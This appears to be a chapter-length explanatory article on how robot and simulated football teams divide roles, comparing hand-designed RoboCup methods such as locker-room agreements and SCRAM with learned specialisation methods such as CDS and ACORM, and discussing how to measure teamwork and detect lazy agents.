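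B-Human's passing rule resembles the calculation behind off-ball scoring opportunity. For each teammate except the goalkeeper, the robot with the ball multiplies the estimated chance that a pass would succeed by the estimated chance that the receiver would score. It passes to the teammate with the highest result if that is better than taking the shot. B-Human's engineers built this rule into their robots, whereas DeepMind's researchers used a similar calculation to judge what their players had learned.

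Hasselbring and colleagues credit the team's victories to both its existing software for team play and its new walking and kicking skills. Its robots could reach 2 metres a second. A team that reaches the ball first and kicks it accurately may win with ordinary tactics, so the victories don't show that hand-written teamwork is better than learned teamwork.

Their design also suggests that some crowding is sensible. Each robot estimates the ball's position separately, and the estimates sometimes differ. The engineers therefore adjusted the rules so that two robots would sometimes chase the ball, because otherwise sometimes none would. A perfect score for division of labour could mean that robots with imperfect information were leaving the ball to each other too often.

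## How do RoboCup teams decide who plays which role?

Many successful RoboCup teams, including B-Human, have given their players hand-written roles. This avoids most of the credit assignment problem, but the players still have to make compatible decisions about who goes where, while each sees only part of the pitch and can communicate very little.

### Agreeing before the match

*Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes a *locker-room agreement*, a set of rules for assigning roles that is fixed before the match, much as human teams agree on theirs. Every player stored an identical copy of the rules and applied them to its own observations during the match.

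The agreement describes several *formations*. A formation is a set of roles, such as left midfielder, with one for each player. Each role has a *home range*, within which the player can choose where to stand, and a larger *maximum range*. A player who leaves the maximum range no longer fills the role. The agreement also groups roles into units, such as the midfield, and ranks the roles within each unit by importance. A player may switch only to a role that ranks above its current one, unless it is chasing the ball.

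Suppose centre midfield ranks above left midfield. A switch might go like this:

1. The centre midfielder chases a loose ball beyond its maximum range and announces that it is leaving its position.
2. The left midfielder hears the message. Centre midfield ranks higher, so the rules allow a switch, and the player decides that the vacancy is worth the run.
3. The player changes the role stored in its memory. The code that used to send it to the left now sends it to the centre.
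4. Its later messages include its new role, so teammates who hear one can update their lists of who plays where.

Nobody has to approve the switch. Some teammates may miss the messages and keep an outdated list, but every player always knows its own role. Stone and Veloso programmed the players so that a wrong list might cause a bad pass but would never leave a player waiting for a reply.

The whole team can change formation without any messages, because every player keeps track of the score and the time. Stone and Veloso's 1997 team, CMUnited, normally played with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards (4-4-2). Near the end of a game, it switched to 3-3-4 if it was losing by as many goals as there were minutes left, and to 8-2-0 if it was winning by that margin. For example, all the players would switch to 3-3-4 at once if they were losing 0–2 with two minutes left.

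Stone and Veloso also let a single player order a change. Every message included the sender's current formation and the time the team had adopted it, and players switched to the more recent formation. When the goalkeeper announced a change only once from the far end of the pitch, fewer than half of its teammates heard it directly. The change still reached the whole team in 3.4 seconds on average, although the slowest took almost 24 seconds.

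A team with flexible positions and rehearsed set pieces won 34 of 38 test matches against an otherwise identical team with neither, and lost one. With flexible positions but no set pieces, it won 26 and lost six. These tests don't show how much of the benefit of flexible positions came from players switching roles and how much came from moving with the ball within a role.

### SCRAM: matching players to positions

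Ranking roles determines which switches a player may make, but it doesn't find the best arrangement for the whole team. *SCRAM* (MacAlpine, Price and Stone, 2015) treats role assignment as a problem of matching players to a list of positions, given the players' locations. Its algorithms minimise the longest run any player has to make, because a formation isn't complete until the last player arrives.

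Suppose player A stands at 0 metres on a line and player B at 2 metres. The team needs one player at 4 metres and one at 6 metres, and both players run at 1 metre a second.

| Assignment | A runs | B runs | Total distance | Formation complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to 4, B to 6 | 4 m | 4 m | 8 m | After 4 seconds |
| A to 6, B to 4 | 6 m | 2 m | 8 m | After 6 seconds |

A simple rule would start with the shortest available run and send B to 4. A would then run to 6 and collide with B on the way. Minimising the total distance doesn't help, because both assignments total 8 metres. SCRAM sends A to 4 and B to 6, which is faster and avoids the collision.

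The same reasoning rules out collisions in general. Suppose two players running at the same speed would meet at some point. Both would have run equally far to get there, so they could swap targets at that point without increasing the longer run. If they swapped at the start instead, each could run straight to its new target, which would make the longer run shorter. So any assignment with a collision can be improved. The proof assumes that players are points moving in straight lines at equal speeds. Real robots have width and sometimes fall over, so they can still collide.

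Ten players can fill ten positions in about 3.6 million ways. The faster version of SCRAM avoids checking them all:

1. It lists the distance from every player to every position, from shortest to longest.
2. It allows these runs one at a time, in that order, until every player can have a different position. The last run allowed is the shortest possible longest run.
3. It discards all longer runs. From those that remain, it chooses the assignment with the smallest sum of squared distances, using a standard matching method called the Hungarian algorithm.

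For ten players this took 0.016 milliseconds, compared with 318 milliseconds for checking every assignment. The 3D simulator's cycle lasted only 20 milliseconds.

Robots with the same information will calculate the same role assignment, unless two assignments tie exactly. But each robot sees the pitch differently, so players on the University of Texas team, UT Austin Villa, share their estimates of where everyone is. Each player then calculates an assignment for the whole team, and they vote to settle any disagreement.

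Players could also waste time if the best assignment kept changing as they ran. A version of SCRAM that is slower to compute prevents this by minimising the longest run, then the second longest, and so on. Its assignment never changes as long as the target positions stay fixed. The faster version's assignment can change, because squared distances shrink unevenly. Moving from 5 metres away to 4 lowers the square by 9, but moving from 4 to 3 lowers it by only 7.

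MacAlpine and colleagues played 1,000 matches with each method against each of the top three 3D teams of 2013. The table gives UT Austin Villa's average goal difference.

| How players got their roles | Against Apollo3D | Against UT Austin Villa with SCRAM | Against FC Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRAM, faster version | 0.70 | 0 (same team) | 0.50 |
| Fixed by shirt number | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
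| Shortest run first | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.32 |

*Source: MacAlpine and colleagues.*

UT Austin Villa did better with SCRAM than with fixed roles against the two outside teams, by 0.09 to 0.14 goals per match. When the SCRAM and fixed-role versions of the team played each other, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The shortest-run rule did worse than fixed roles against all three opponents, so a poor method of switching roles can be worse than not switching. In the 2D league, adding SCRAM to a standard team improved its results by about 0.1 goals per match over 10,000 matches.

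UT Austin Villa used the slower version's rule when it won the 3D title in 2011, 2012 and 2014, but better running and kicking make much more difference than a tenth of a goal. FC Portugal's results collapsed in 2026 after the league changed its simulator. Magma beat it 10–0, according to Offenburg University's *Team Magma Celebrates Four Easy Wins* (2026).

### Learning which role to take

SCRAM assigns players to positions without estimating whether the assignment will lead to a goal. In *Off-Policy General Value Functions to Represent Dynamic Role Assignments*, Abeyruwan, Seekircher and Visser (2014) tried to get agents in the 3D league to learn which assignments do. A *general value function* predicts how much of a chosen reward an agent will collect if it follows a chosen policy until a chosen stopping point. They used these functions to estimate how much reward a player could expect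 from taking each role.

The researchers designed the 13 roles themselves, most with target positions that moved with the ball. The player judged closest to the ball automatically became the striker, and every two seconds the other outfield players each chose one of the remaining 12 roles. Each player learned independently. Players gained reward when the ball moved forward. They also gained 100 for a goal scored, and lost 100 for a goal conceded and 5 for crowding together.

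The researchers tested two learning algorithms against two semi-finalists from the 2012 tournament. At three a side, one algorithm outperformed the hand-coded roles after only 40 matches. At five a side, it raised the share of matches won against the team Boldhearts from 30% to 50%, but its goal difference remained below that of the hand-coded roles. The gap was wider at seven a side. The other algorithm did not catch up with the hand-coded roles at any team size.

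The number of players choosing at once may explain part of this pattern. With one player in goal and another as striker, a three-a-side team has one player left to choose among 12 roles. At five a side, three players have 12³ = 1,728 combinations of roles, and at seven a side, five players have almost 250,000. Abeyruwan and colleagues thought 200 matches were too few to learn a good policy at seven a side, so their results don't show that learning would fail with more practice. They did not try eleven a side.

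### What the 2D champions designed

The strongest 2D teams combined human design with automatic search. *Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (Prokopenko and Wang, 2016) describes how FC Portugal won in 2000 with a system of formations, player types and rules for exchanging roles. Brainstormers, champions in 2005, 2007 and 2008, trained neural networks for separate parts of the game, such as intercepting the ball or attacking with seven players against eight defenders. The team had concluded that the whole game could not be learned at once with the methods of the time.

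HELIOS used formations that change shape as the ball moves. The designers choose a set of ball positions and specify where every player should stand for each. Lines between these ball positions divide the pitch into triangles. When the ball is inside a triangle, the program blends the arrangements at its three corners. If a left back should stand 10 metres from its goal for one ball position and 20 metres for another, it will stand 15 metres away when the ball is halfway between the two. UT Austin Villa generated the target positions for SCRAM in a similar way.

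In 2010, HELIOS released an updated version of its base code that included a formation editor. Nearly 80% of the league's teams adopted the code over the next few years. HELIOS won six of the eight tournaments from 2017 to 2025.

Gliders, the Australian team that Prokopenko and Wang helped build, beat HELIOS 2–1 in the 2016 final. People had to invent its tactics, such as a rule for when a defender should step forward to catch attackers offside. An evolutionary search then varied the positions and thresholds, tested each version over thousands of matches, and kept the versions that did best. Prokopenko and Wang estimate that the team ran close to 10 million trials. Gliders also turned tactics on or off according to the opponent's name, so part of its strategy was fitted to particular teams.

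### Playing with strangers

Players can't rely on a locker-room agreement if they have never had a chance to make one. Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, without prior coordination, *ad hoc teamwork*. In 2013, RoboCup tested it with drop-in contests, which mixed players from different research groups on the same team. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the 2D league, the 3D league and the Standard Platform League, in which every team uses the same model of real robot.

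In both simulation leagues, a player's score was its average goal difference over all its matches. Everyone on a team got the same score from a match, so the organisers faced the credit assignment problem themselves. They dealt with it as DeepMind had in its 2019 study, by changing the teammates and averaging the results. But there was time for only seven 2D matches, too few for the averages to mean much. When the researchers later replayed the contest over 4,200 matches, the player that had finished last, from AUTMasterminds, came third.

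Players from WrightEagle, that year's 2D champion, finished last in the replay. They lost by an average of 6.2 goals when mixed with players from other teams, although a full WrightEagle team beat UT Austin Villa by 6.5. MacAlpine and colleagues don't explain why. The players may have relied on teammates who shared their agreement, or their program may have malfunctioned on a mixed team. Otherwise, better teams tended to supply better drop-in players.

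UT Austin Villa used SCRAM in the 2D contest, where it could fill gaps left by teammates with fixed roles. Its players averaged 1.66 goals with SCRAM and 1.47 without, but the margin of error is large enough that the difference could be chance. In 3D, role assignment hurt performance, with players who used it averaging 0.57, compared with 0.78 for those who followed a simpler rule: go to the ball if you are closest, and otherwise wait two metres behind it.

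A player that followed the simpler rule but always dribbled instead of kicking did much better still, with an average goal difference of 1.37. UT Austin Villa's players were probably more skilful than most of their teammates, so a pass often gave the ball to somebody worse. Goal difference therefore rewarded players for keeping the ball. That may be the most helpful thing a strong player can do for a weak team, but a score that rewards it can't show whether the player is good at cooperating.

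In the real-robot contest, three human judges also rated each player from 0 to 10 and were told to focus on teamwork, not skill. Ranking the six teams by the judges' ratings or by goal difference gave the same first, fifth and sixth places, but a different order for second to fourth. UT Austin Villa had a negative goal difference, yet the judges rated its teamwork above that of rUNSWift, which had a positive one.

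However, human judges can overlook off-ball players, and designers can exploit this. In RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2014 Drop-in Player Strategies*, one team said its robot avoided becoming the goalkeeper because "looking active, passing and scoring were better rewarded". Another team, HTWK, had its robot hold a defensive position behind the centre circle. Other designers made few changes for unfamiliar teammates. According to RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies*, Berlin United used its normal role-switching code, in which a robot uses its teammates' reports to decide whether it is closest to the ball. That works only if the teammates send accurate messages. In the 2013 3D contest, only UT Austin Villa used the shared message format.

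### Separating teamwork from skill

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to subtract skill from the score:

teamwork = average goal difference in mixed teams − goal difference expected from skill

To estimate skill, they played teams made up entirely of copies of one player against teams made up of copies of another. If relSkill(a, b) is a's average winning margin over b in these matches, N is the number of different players and K is the number on a team, then

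skill(a) = [1 / (K(N − 1))] × Σ relSkill(a, b)

where the sum runs over all the other players b. This is a's average winning margin divided by K, because a makes up only one Kth of a mixed team.

MacAlpine and Stone tested the measure on ten players whose abilities they knew. The players had five different top speeds, with one good teammate and one poor one at each speed. The poor teammates ran to the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer. The fastest player's winning margins over the nine others added up to 8.22, so with five players on a team, its skill was 8.22/(5 × 9) = 0.183.

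| Player | Mixed-team goal difference | Skill | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, good teammate | 0.204 | 0.183 | 0.021 |
| Full speed, poor teammate | 0.109 | 0.183 | −0.074 |
| 60% speed, good teammate | −0.055 | −0.174 | 0.119 |
| 60% speed, poor teammate | −0.196 | −0.174 | −0.022 |

*Source: MacAlpine and Stone.*

The teamwork score ranked all five good teammates above all five poor ones, while goal difference alone ranked the fastest poor teammate above three of the good ones. Goal difference reflected teamwork only when players had equal skill. Each poor teammate's goal difference was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of the good teammate with the same speed.

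The teamwork score is itself biased towards weak players. In a test with a wider range of speeds, a slow player with poor teamwork scored higher than three faster players with good teamwork. This may be because a slow player does less damage on a mixed team, where faster teammates can reach the ball first. To correct the bias, MacAlpine and Stone added reference players that differed in skill but had the same teamwork. They used these players to estimate how much the score depended on skill, then removed that part. The corrected score again separated good teammates from poor ones.

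The researchers then applied the corrected score to the players from the 2015 3D contest. UT Austin Villa came first, and most of the players with low uncorrected teamwork scores got in their teammates' way when going to the ball. The result depends on a statistical model, because they played only 1,000 of the 378,378 possible team combinations.

The measure also uses a broad sense of "skill". A team of copies can use its own locker-room agreement, so excellent coordination among familiar teammates counts as skill. A player that coordinates well with its copies but badly with strangers will get a low teamwork score, which makes sense for a drop-in contest but would be misleading as a general measure of cooperation.

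### What designers can check, and what they miss

People can read designed roles before a match and work out what the team will do. CMUnited's formation rule takes three lines, and anyone can calculate what it will do at 0–2 with two minutes left. A proof shows that players using SCRAM won't collide if its assumptions hold. Actual matches are harder to follow, because each player acts on its own memory and the messages it happened to hear. CMUnited's developers therefore built a tool that could show in detail why a player acted as it did at any moment. Prokopenko and Wang consider it the league's first major innovation.

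But a clear rule can still be wrong for a situation its designers did not consider. Before the 1997 semi-final, CMUnited's designers saw that their opponent, AT-Humboldt, was the favourite, so they changed the agreement to make the team start more defensively, but they left in the rule for attacking when behind. Near the end, with the match already lost, the team switched to a 3-3-4 formation as instructed. It lost 6–0, and Stone and Veloso suspect that the score would have been closer without the switch.

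Better roles probably wouldn't have been enough to win that match. AT-Humboldt's players had found a way to kick the ball faster than the simulator's developers thought possible, and no team could stop their shots.

Reading a rule can also show what it leaves out. SCRAM's formula contains only the distances from players to positions, so the algorithm clearly ignores opponents when it assigns roles. Abeyruwan's learned system received the opponents' positions, but its inputs alone don't show how it used them. Finding out would require a test like the one DeepMind's researchers used to measure a teammate's influence. Gliders falls between the two, because a person can read the condition that makes a defender step forward, but the exact threshold may have no explanation except that the team won more matches with it during the search.

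For teams that can agree on rules in advance, the evidence favours designed roles, at least with the amount of training that Abeyruwan and colleagues could run. The evidence for them is weaker in mixed teams, where UT Austin Villa's role assignment had no clear benefit in 2D and made results worse in 3D. A designer can also write rules for playing with unfamiliar teammates, but has to guess how they will behave.

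## When do identical learners take on different roles?

Two attackers are waiting for a cross, and the attack succeeds only if one runs to the near post and the other to the far post. They use copies of the same policy, receive the same observation and choose at the same moment. If each goes to the near post with probability p, the chance that they end up at different posts is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

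The attack's chance of success is highest at p = 0.5, where it is one half. A more decisive policy succeeds less often, 18% of the time at p = 0.9 and never at p = 1. More training can't raise the success rate above one half, because two copies with the same information can't reliably do different things.

RoboCup's designers solve this problem by assigning positions in advance. Learners need some other difference between them, such as a shirt number that the network receives as an extra input. The shared policy can then send number 9 to the near post and number 10 to the far post every time. A difference in what the players observe also works. If one attacker starts closer to the near post, both can follow the rule that the closer player goes there and the other goes to the far post. But if each attacker independently misjudges who is closer 10% of the time, they split up in only 82% of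 attacks (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because they still go to different posts when both are wrong).

Copies can also separate by chance if they have time to try again. Suppose two attackers each pick a post at random, and whenever they notice they have picked the same one, both pick again. The chance that they are still together after three picks is one in eight, but the cross may arrive before then.

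Players that learn separately don't need a label to take on different roles. If the attackers go to the near post with probabilities p and q, the chance of success is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. So when the second attacker goes to the near post only 40% of the time, the first does better by going there more often. Once the first goes there more than half the time, the second does better by staying away. A small chance difference early in training grows until each attacker has its own post, and it determines which post each one gets.

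Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied this game as the "XOR game" in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that a shared policy without labels can't solve it, and that separate policies trained by policy gradient can.

### Why value decomposition has trouble with two posts

QMIX and QPLEX require the players' separate best choices to form the team's best choice. The two-post game has two equally good combinations, near–far and far–near. If the first attacker's network prefers the near post, these methods must give far–near a lower team value than near–far, although both are worth 1. If neither attacker has a preference, they must give all four combinations the same value, including the two that are worth nothing. Fu and colleagues proved that no method with this requirement can represent the game correctly.

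When both attackers choose at random between the near and far posts, a run to either post succeeds half the time. VDN therefore assigns a value of 0.5 to every combination, and neither attacker learns anything about where to go.

But a team needs only one of the two good combinations, so a wrong value for the other may do no harm. When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on choices that mostly followed the players' current preferences, each method learned a value close to 1 for one good combination, which was enough to solve the game even though other values stayed wrong. The proof is therefore weaker evidence against value decomposition than it first seems.

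The trouble was more serious in Bridge, a longer game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must step aside and wait. They lose reward at every step according to how far they are from their goals, and the best possible score is −0.48. Separate policies and a shared policy with identity labels both reached this score. A shared policy without labels scored −0.64, a fairly small loss, probably because the agents could try again after blocking each other. QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. These averages cover only three training runs, but the gap is large.

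Labels also helped in StarCraft, even though units there usually see slightly different things. On a map with five marines against six, a shared PPO policy won 35% of battles without labels and 89% with them. On another map the label made almost no difference. Separate networks did about as well as labels in small teams but much worse in some large ones. On one ten-unit map they won 13% of battles, compared with 91% for a shared policy with labels. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models. Each separate network also learns only from its own player's experience, which would be a handicap in an eleven-a-side match.

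Song and colleagues compared shared and separate networks in their football drills. Separate networks did slightly better in some drills and worse in the counterattacks, and they took considerably longer to train. Sharing a network makes players more likely to end up alike, but it didn't hurt performance much in these drills.

### How a shared reward produced a goalkeeper

Labels and separate networks make different roles possible, but players also need a reward that makes those roles worth learning. Balch tested this in *Learning Roles* (1997) with simulated teams of four identical robots.

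Each robot had three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, getting behind it, and dropping into the back third of the pitch. It learned which skill to use when it was behind the ball and which to use when it wasn't. Each robot therefore had 3 × 3 = 9 possible policies, and a team of four had 9⁴ = 6,561 possible combinations. The opponents, three forwards and a goalkeeper, followed fixed, hand-written policies. All four tried to get behind the ball. Once there, the forwards moved to the ball and the goalkeeper stayed back.

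Balch trained ten teams under each of two rewards. With the *shared reward*, every robot got +1 when its team scored and −1 when it conceded. With the *local reward*, only the robot closest to the ball at that moment got the +1 or −1.

| | Shared reward | Local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score against the hand-written team | 6–4 | 4–6 |
| Roles after training | One forward, with goalkeepers and "mid-backs" | Four forwards |
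| Social entropy | 1.5 | 0 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |

*Source: Balch.*

A mid-back always tried to get behind the ball, wherever the ball was. Every team with the shared reward ended up with one forward, one or two mid-backs and one or two goalkeepers. In some of these teams, one robot kept switching between goalkeeper and mid-back.

*Social entropy* measures how varied a team is. If p_c is the share of robots that follow policy c, then

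H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

A team with one forward, two mid-backs and one goalkeeper has shares of ¼, ½ and ¼, so its social entropy is H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Scores for four robots range from 0, when all are identical, to 2, when all are different. The hand-written team scores 0.81. Social entropy doesn't measure whether the differences are useful.

The local reward failed because it penalized defending. A goalkeeper is often the robot closest to the ball when the other team scores, and hardly ever when its own team does. A goalkeeper would therefore collect many penalties and almost no rewards, so each robot did better as a forward. Under the shared reward, a goalkeeper gained from every goal the forward scored and from every goal the goalkeeper itself prevented.

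Balch's local reward measured who was near the ball, which is a poor guide to who contributed, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing credit prevents roles from forming. A difference reward that used leaving the goal as the default action would have credited the goalkeeper for its saves. The experiment does show that an individual reward can be worse than not dividing credit if it fails to credit players away from the ball.

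The task was also much easier because the robots had few choices. A robot with two situations and three skills can try each skill in each situation many times, whereas a player in Google's simulator must learn how to defend before it can discover that defending is useful. Balch used the same shared reward for a RoboCup entry, described in *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*.

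### When specialists beat all-rounders

Different roles are not always an advantage. Suppose a team needs both attack and defence, and its result depends on whichever it does worse. Two players can specialise in one job each, or both can split their effort equally. The better choice depends on how much a player contributes to a job with half their effort, compared with all of it.

| Worth of half a player's effort on a job | Two specialists: score for each job | Two all-rounders: score for each job |
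|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |

Teams of specialists do better than teams of all-rounders when putting half the effort into a task brings less than half the benefit. Goalkeeping is probably like this, because a goalkeeper who spends half the match upfield may miss the shots that matter. All-rounders do better when the first bit of effort brings most of the benefit. The two-post game is an extreme case that favours specialists, because running to a spot halfway between the posts earns nothing.

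Amir, Bettini and Prorok generalized this idea in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025). They proved that when team members divide their effort among several tasks, the curvature of the reward determines whether a varied team can do better than a uniform one. The first and last rows of the table differ in this curvature, with returns to effort increasing in the first and diminishing in the last. A designer could check the curvature before training to find out whether roles are worth encouraging.

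Allowing players to differ is less risky than forcing them to differ, because players who are free to specialise can still end up alike. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* examined pairs of agents that had to work together without communicating. Policies that let teammates specialise generally did as well as or better than policies that forced them to be alike.

### Rewarding players for being different

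One way to encourage roles is to reward players for behaving in ways that reveal who they are. Chenghao Li and colleagues developed a method of this kind, known as CDS, in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its networks have a part that all players share and a part for each player alone. The extra reward comes from the *mutual information* between a player's identity and its behaviour, which is the average of

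log₂ [P(identity, given the behaviour) / P(identity)]

Suppose an observer watches one of the two attackers and has to guess whether it is number 9 or number 10. If each attacker always runs to its own post, seeing the run raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 100%, and the mutual information between the player's identity and its run is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If each runs to its usual post three times out of four, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits. If both behave the same way, it is zero.

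Such a reward can help players explore different options early in training. But they would also receive the full bit if number 9 ran to the near post and number 10 ran to the corner flag. The players have to learn which differences are useful from the reward for goals, and a large identity reward could outweigh it.

Fu and colleagues compared CDS with two versions of PPO that had no reward for diversity. The table shows the percentage of football drills won (median of six training runs).

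| Drill | PPO with identity labels | PPO with separate networks | CDS with QMIX | CDS with QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 90.7 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Counterattack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Counterattack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 75.1 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 83.5 | 86.8 |

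*Source: Fu and colleagues.*

The best version of PPO won more often than the best version of CDS in five of the six drills. However, the two methods differ in both learning algorithm and reward, so measuring the effect of rewarding diversity would require comparing CDS with plain QMIX and QPLEX under the same conditions. In five of the six drills, plain QMIX won more often in Song and colleagues' benchmark than CDS with QMIX did here, but the two studies used different settings.

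The players in Fu's main football comparison received separate rewards for scoring and advancing the ball, not a team reward, so the experiment did not test whether players can find roles from a shared result. Song and colleagues also point out that Fu's players had an extra action that let the simulator's built-in script choose for them. Some of the coordination may have come from that script.

The separate rewards may have discouraged passing, much as Balch's local reward discouraged defending. When Fu and colleagues trained HAPPO with a shared reward, it won 93.5% of the time in the pass-and-shoot drill and 98.7% in run, pass and shoot, far more than either version of PPO in the table. But HAPPO did worse in both counterattacks, where its results varied enormously between runs. HAPPO is also a different algorithm from PPO, so isolating the effect of the reward would require training the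 same algorithm with each one.

### Paying forwards and defenders differently

A designer can also give players different incentives by rewarding them differently for goals. In the earlier of their two studies, Song and colleagues included an option that rewards forwards more for scoring and penalizes them less for conceding, and does the opposite for defenders.

Suppose joining an attack raises the chance of scoring by 10 percentage points and the chance of conceding by 12. With the usual rewards of +1 and −1, joining is worth 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 to every player. If forwards instead get 1.5 for a goal and −0.5 for conceding, and defenders get 0.5 and −1.5, joining is worth 0.15 − 0.06 = +0.09 to a forward and 0.05 − 0.18 = −0.13 to a defender. The same network can learn both decisions if its input includes the player's position, as it did in Song and colleagues' study.

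But the forward in this example makes a run that hurts the team. Teammates who value goals differently no longer have the same interests, so each may do what is best for its own position. Smaller differences would reduce this danger but also make the roles less distinct. Song and colleagues list this reward as one of many for shaping different styles of play, so its separate effect on winning is unknown.

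### Roles that players learn and pass on

CDS distinguishes every player from every other player, but a football team may need three defenders who behave alike. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the method, called ACORM, looks for groups instead. It works in four steps:

1. A network summarises what each player has observed and done so far as a list of 128 numbers.
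2. From time to time, a standard clustering method sorts the players into groups with similar summaries. The main experiments used three groups.
3. A second network turns each summary into 64 numbers that represent the player's role. Training makes these numbers more similar within a group and less similar between groups.
4. Each player uses its role numbers to choose actions. During training, an attention mechanism also feeds all the players' role numbers into QMIX's mixing network.

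For each player, the third step minimises

−log [S / (S + D)]

where S adds up the exponentials of its similarity scores with players in its own group, and D does the same for players in other groups. If a defender has a similarity of 2 with one fellow defender and 0 with three attackers, then S = e² ≈ 7.4, D = 3 and the loss is 0.34. If all four similarities were 0, the loss would be 1.39.

The fourth step connects roles with credit assignment. In ACORM, the mixing weights depend on both the state of the match and the kinds of player on the pitch, so a change in a defender's value could count for more when nobody else is defending.

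Hu and colleagues tested ACORM mainly in StarCraft. In one battle, the groups changed as the fighting went on, and by the end one group consisted of dead units. Those units behaved distinctively but had no role that served the team. The clusters show which units have had similar experiences, so somebody still has to check whether units in different groups are doing different jobs. The number of groups had little effect on performance, though it fell slightly when the researchers sorted five units into five groups, so that no two could share a role.

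The football evidence is weaker. ACORM learned faster than QMIX and CDS in three drills, but each test lasted only two million steps, and Hu and colleagues did not compare it with PPO on these drills. In one drill, a lone attacker runs at the goalkeeper with five opponents behind. Song and colleagues left drills like this out of their benchmark because they involve no cooperation, so any improvement on this one is unlikely to come from a better division of roles.

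Simple identity labels can compete with more elaborate methods. RODE, another method for learning roles, gives each role a limited set of actions, which in football might mean a defender who can't shoot. In Fu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, PPO with identity labels did at least as well as RODE on nine of ten maps. This makes the labels a good baseline, though it doesn't show that learned roles are useless, because the learning algorithms also differed.

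Learned roles might be more valuable when the size of the team changes. A label for player 8 means nothing to a network trained with four players. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, adapted QMIX so that players contribute to roles and roles contribute to the team:

Q_tot = b + Σₖ wₖ f(bₖ + Σᵢ wᵢₖ Qᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is player i's value, wᵢₖ is its share of role k, and wₖ is the importance of that role. The function f and the constants b and bₖ adjust the scale. The shares for each role add up to 1 across the team. The network calculates each player's share from that player's own observation, so the same network can handle four players or eight.

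In one study, four agents trained on 50 expert demonstrations of a hunting game, and training then continued with eight agents who learned from reward alone. Some agents had to guard camps while others hunted, and the game ended with a penalty if the prey entered a camp. With three camps to guard, the agents learned the best strategy, while a team trained with QMIX learned a worse one. QMIX's mixing network couldn't be transferred from the smaller team, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of roles from the benefit of a head start.

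Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method in StarCraft but not in football. The method might suit a move from five-a-side to eleven-a-side matches, because new players could join existing roles. Football would be harder than the hunting game in at least one way, because a defender has to keep adjusting to the ball, the opponents and the other defenders, while a guard can stay in its camp.

### One scorer and many decoys

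In the full games of Song and colleagues' benchmark, players behaved differently without any reward for diversity. One attacker usually took the shot while teammates drew defenders away. Independent PPO and the centrally controlled MAT both produced this pattern, so it doesn't depend on a particular way of dividing credit. The players shared a network, but their positions gave them different observations.

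A teammate that draws a defender away has a role if its run helps the team, but it could also be a lazy agent that leaves the work to the scorer. Watching a replay isn't enough to tell which, because a useful decoy run and an aimless jog may look the same, and a scripted defender may follow either.

Pass statistics don't help much either. *How Does AI Play Football?* (Scott, Fujii and Onishi, 2022) analysed passing networks in Google's simulator, where one learner controlled whichever player was active and a script moved the rest. Its *betweenness* measure counts how many of the shortest passing routes between teammates go through a given player. Stronger versions of the learner had a wider spread of betweenness within the team (correlation 0.65). Scott and colleagues interpret this as more balanced passing and less dependence on one player. But the spread is also wide when every route goes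 through a single playmaker, so the result could mean the opposite. Passing networks also leave out a decoy who never touches the ball.

A better test is to replay the same attacks with one teammate holding position and see whether the chance of a goal drops, which is the comparison behind a difference reward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 attacks each with and without the teammate's run. They should also hold back several teammates at once, in case two decoys do the same job and holding back only one makes no difference.

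A player may make a useful run by accident. To find out whether the player is responding to the defence, researchers could move one defender and see whether the run changes. DeepMind's researchers used a similar method to measure the influence of the ball and of teammates. Researchers could also swap the starting positions of the scorer and another player. The role belongs to the scorer if that player still behaves the same way from the new position, and depends on the situation if the other player takes over the behaviour.

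These tests can show that a teammate has a role, but they can't rule out that it is also a lazy agent. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time if a winger stands still and 13% if it makes a decoy run, but would succeed 18% of the time if the winger had learned to receive a pass and shoot. The decoy run is a role because it helps the attack. The winger may still be a lazy agent if its teammate's early success kept it from learning the better option.

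To look for unused ability, researchers could freeze the other players and continue training the winger alone, with extra exploration. A large improvement would show that the winger could have contributed more. It wouldn't show why the winger hadn't, since any undertrained player might improve. To find the cause, researchers would have to train several new teams, some starting with a strong scorer and others with a weak one. If wingers learned to shoot beside the weak scorer but not beside the strong one, the strong scorer's success would be the likely cause.

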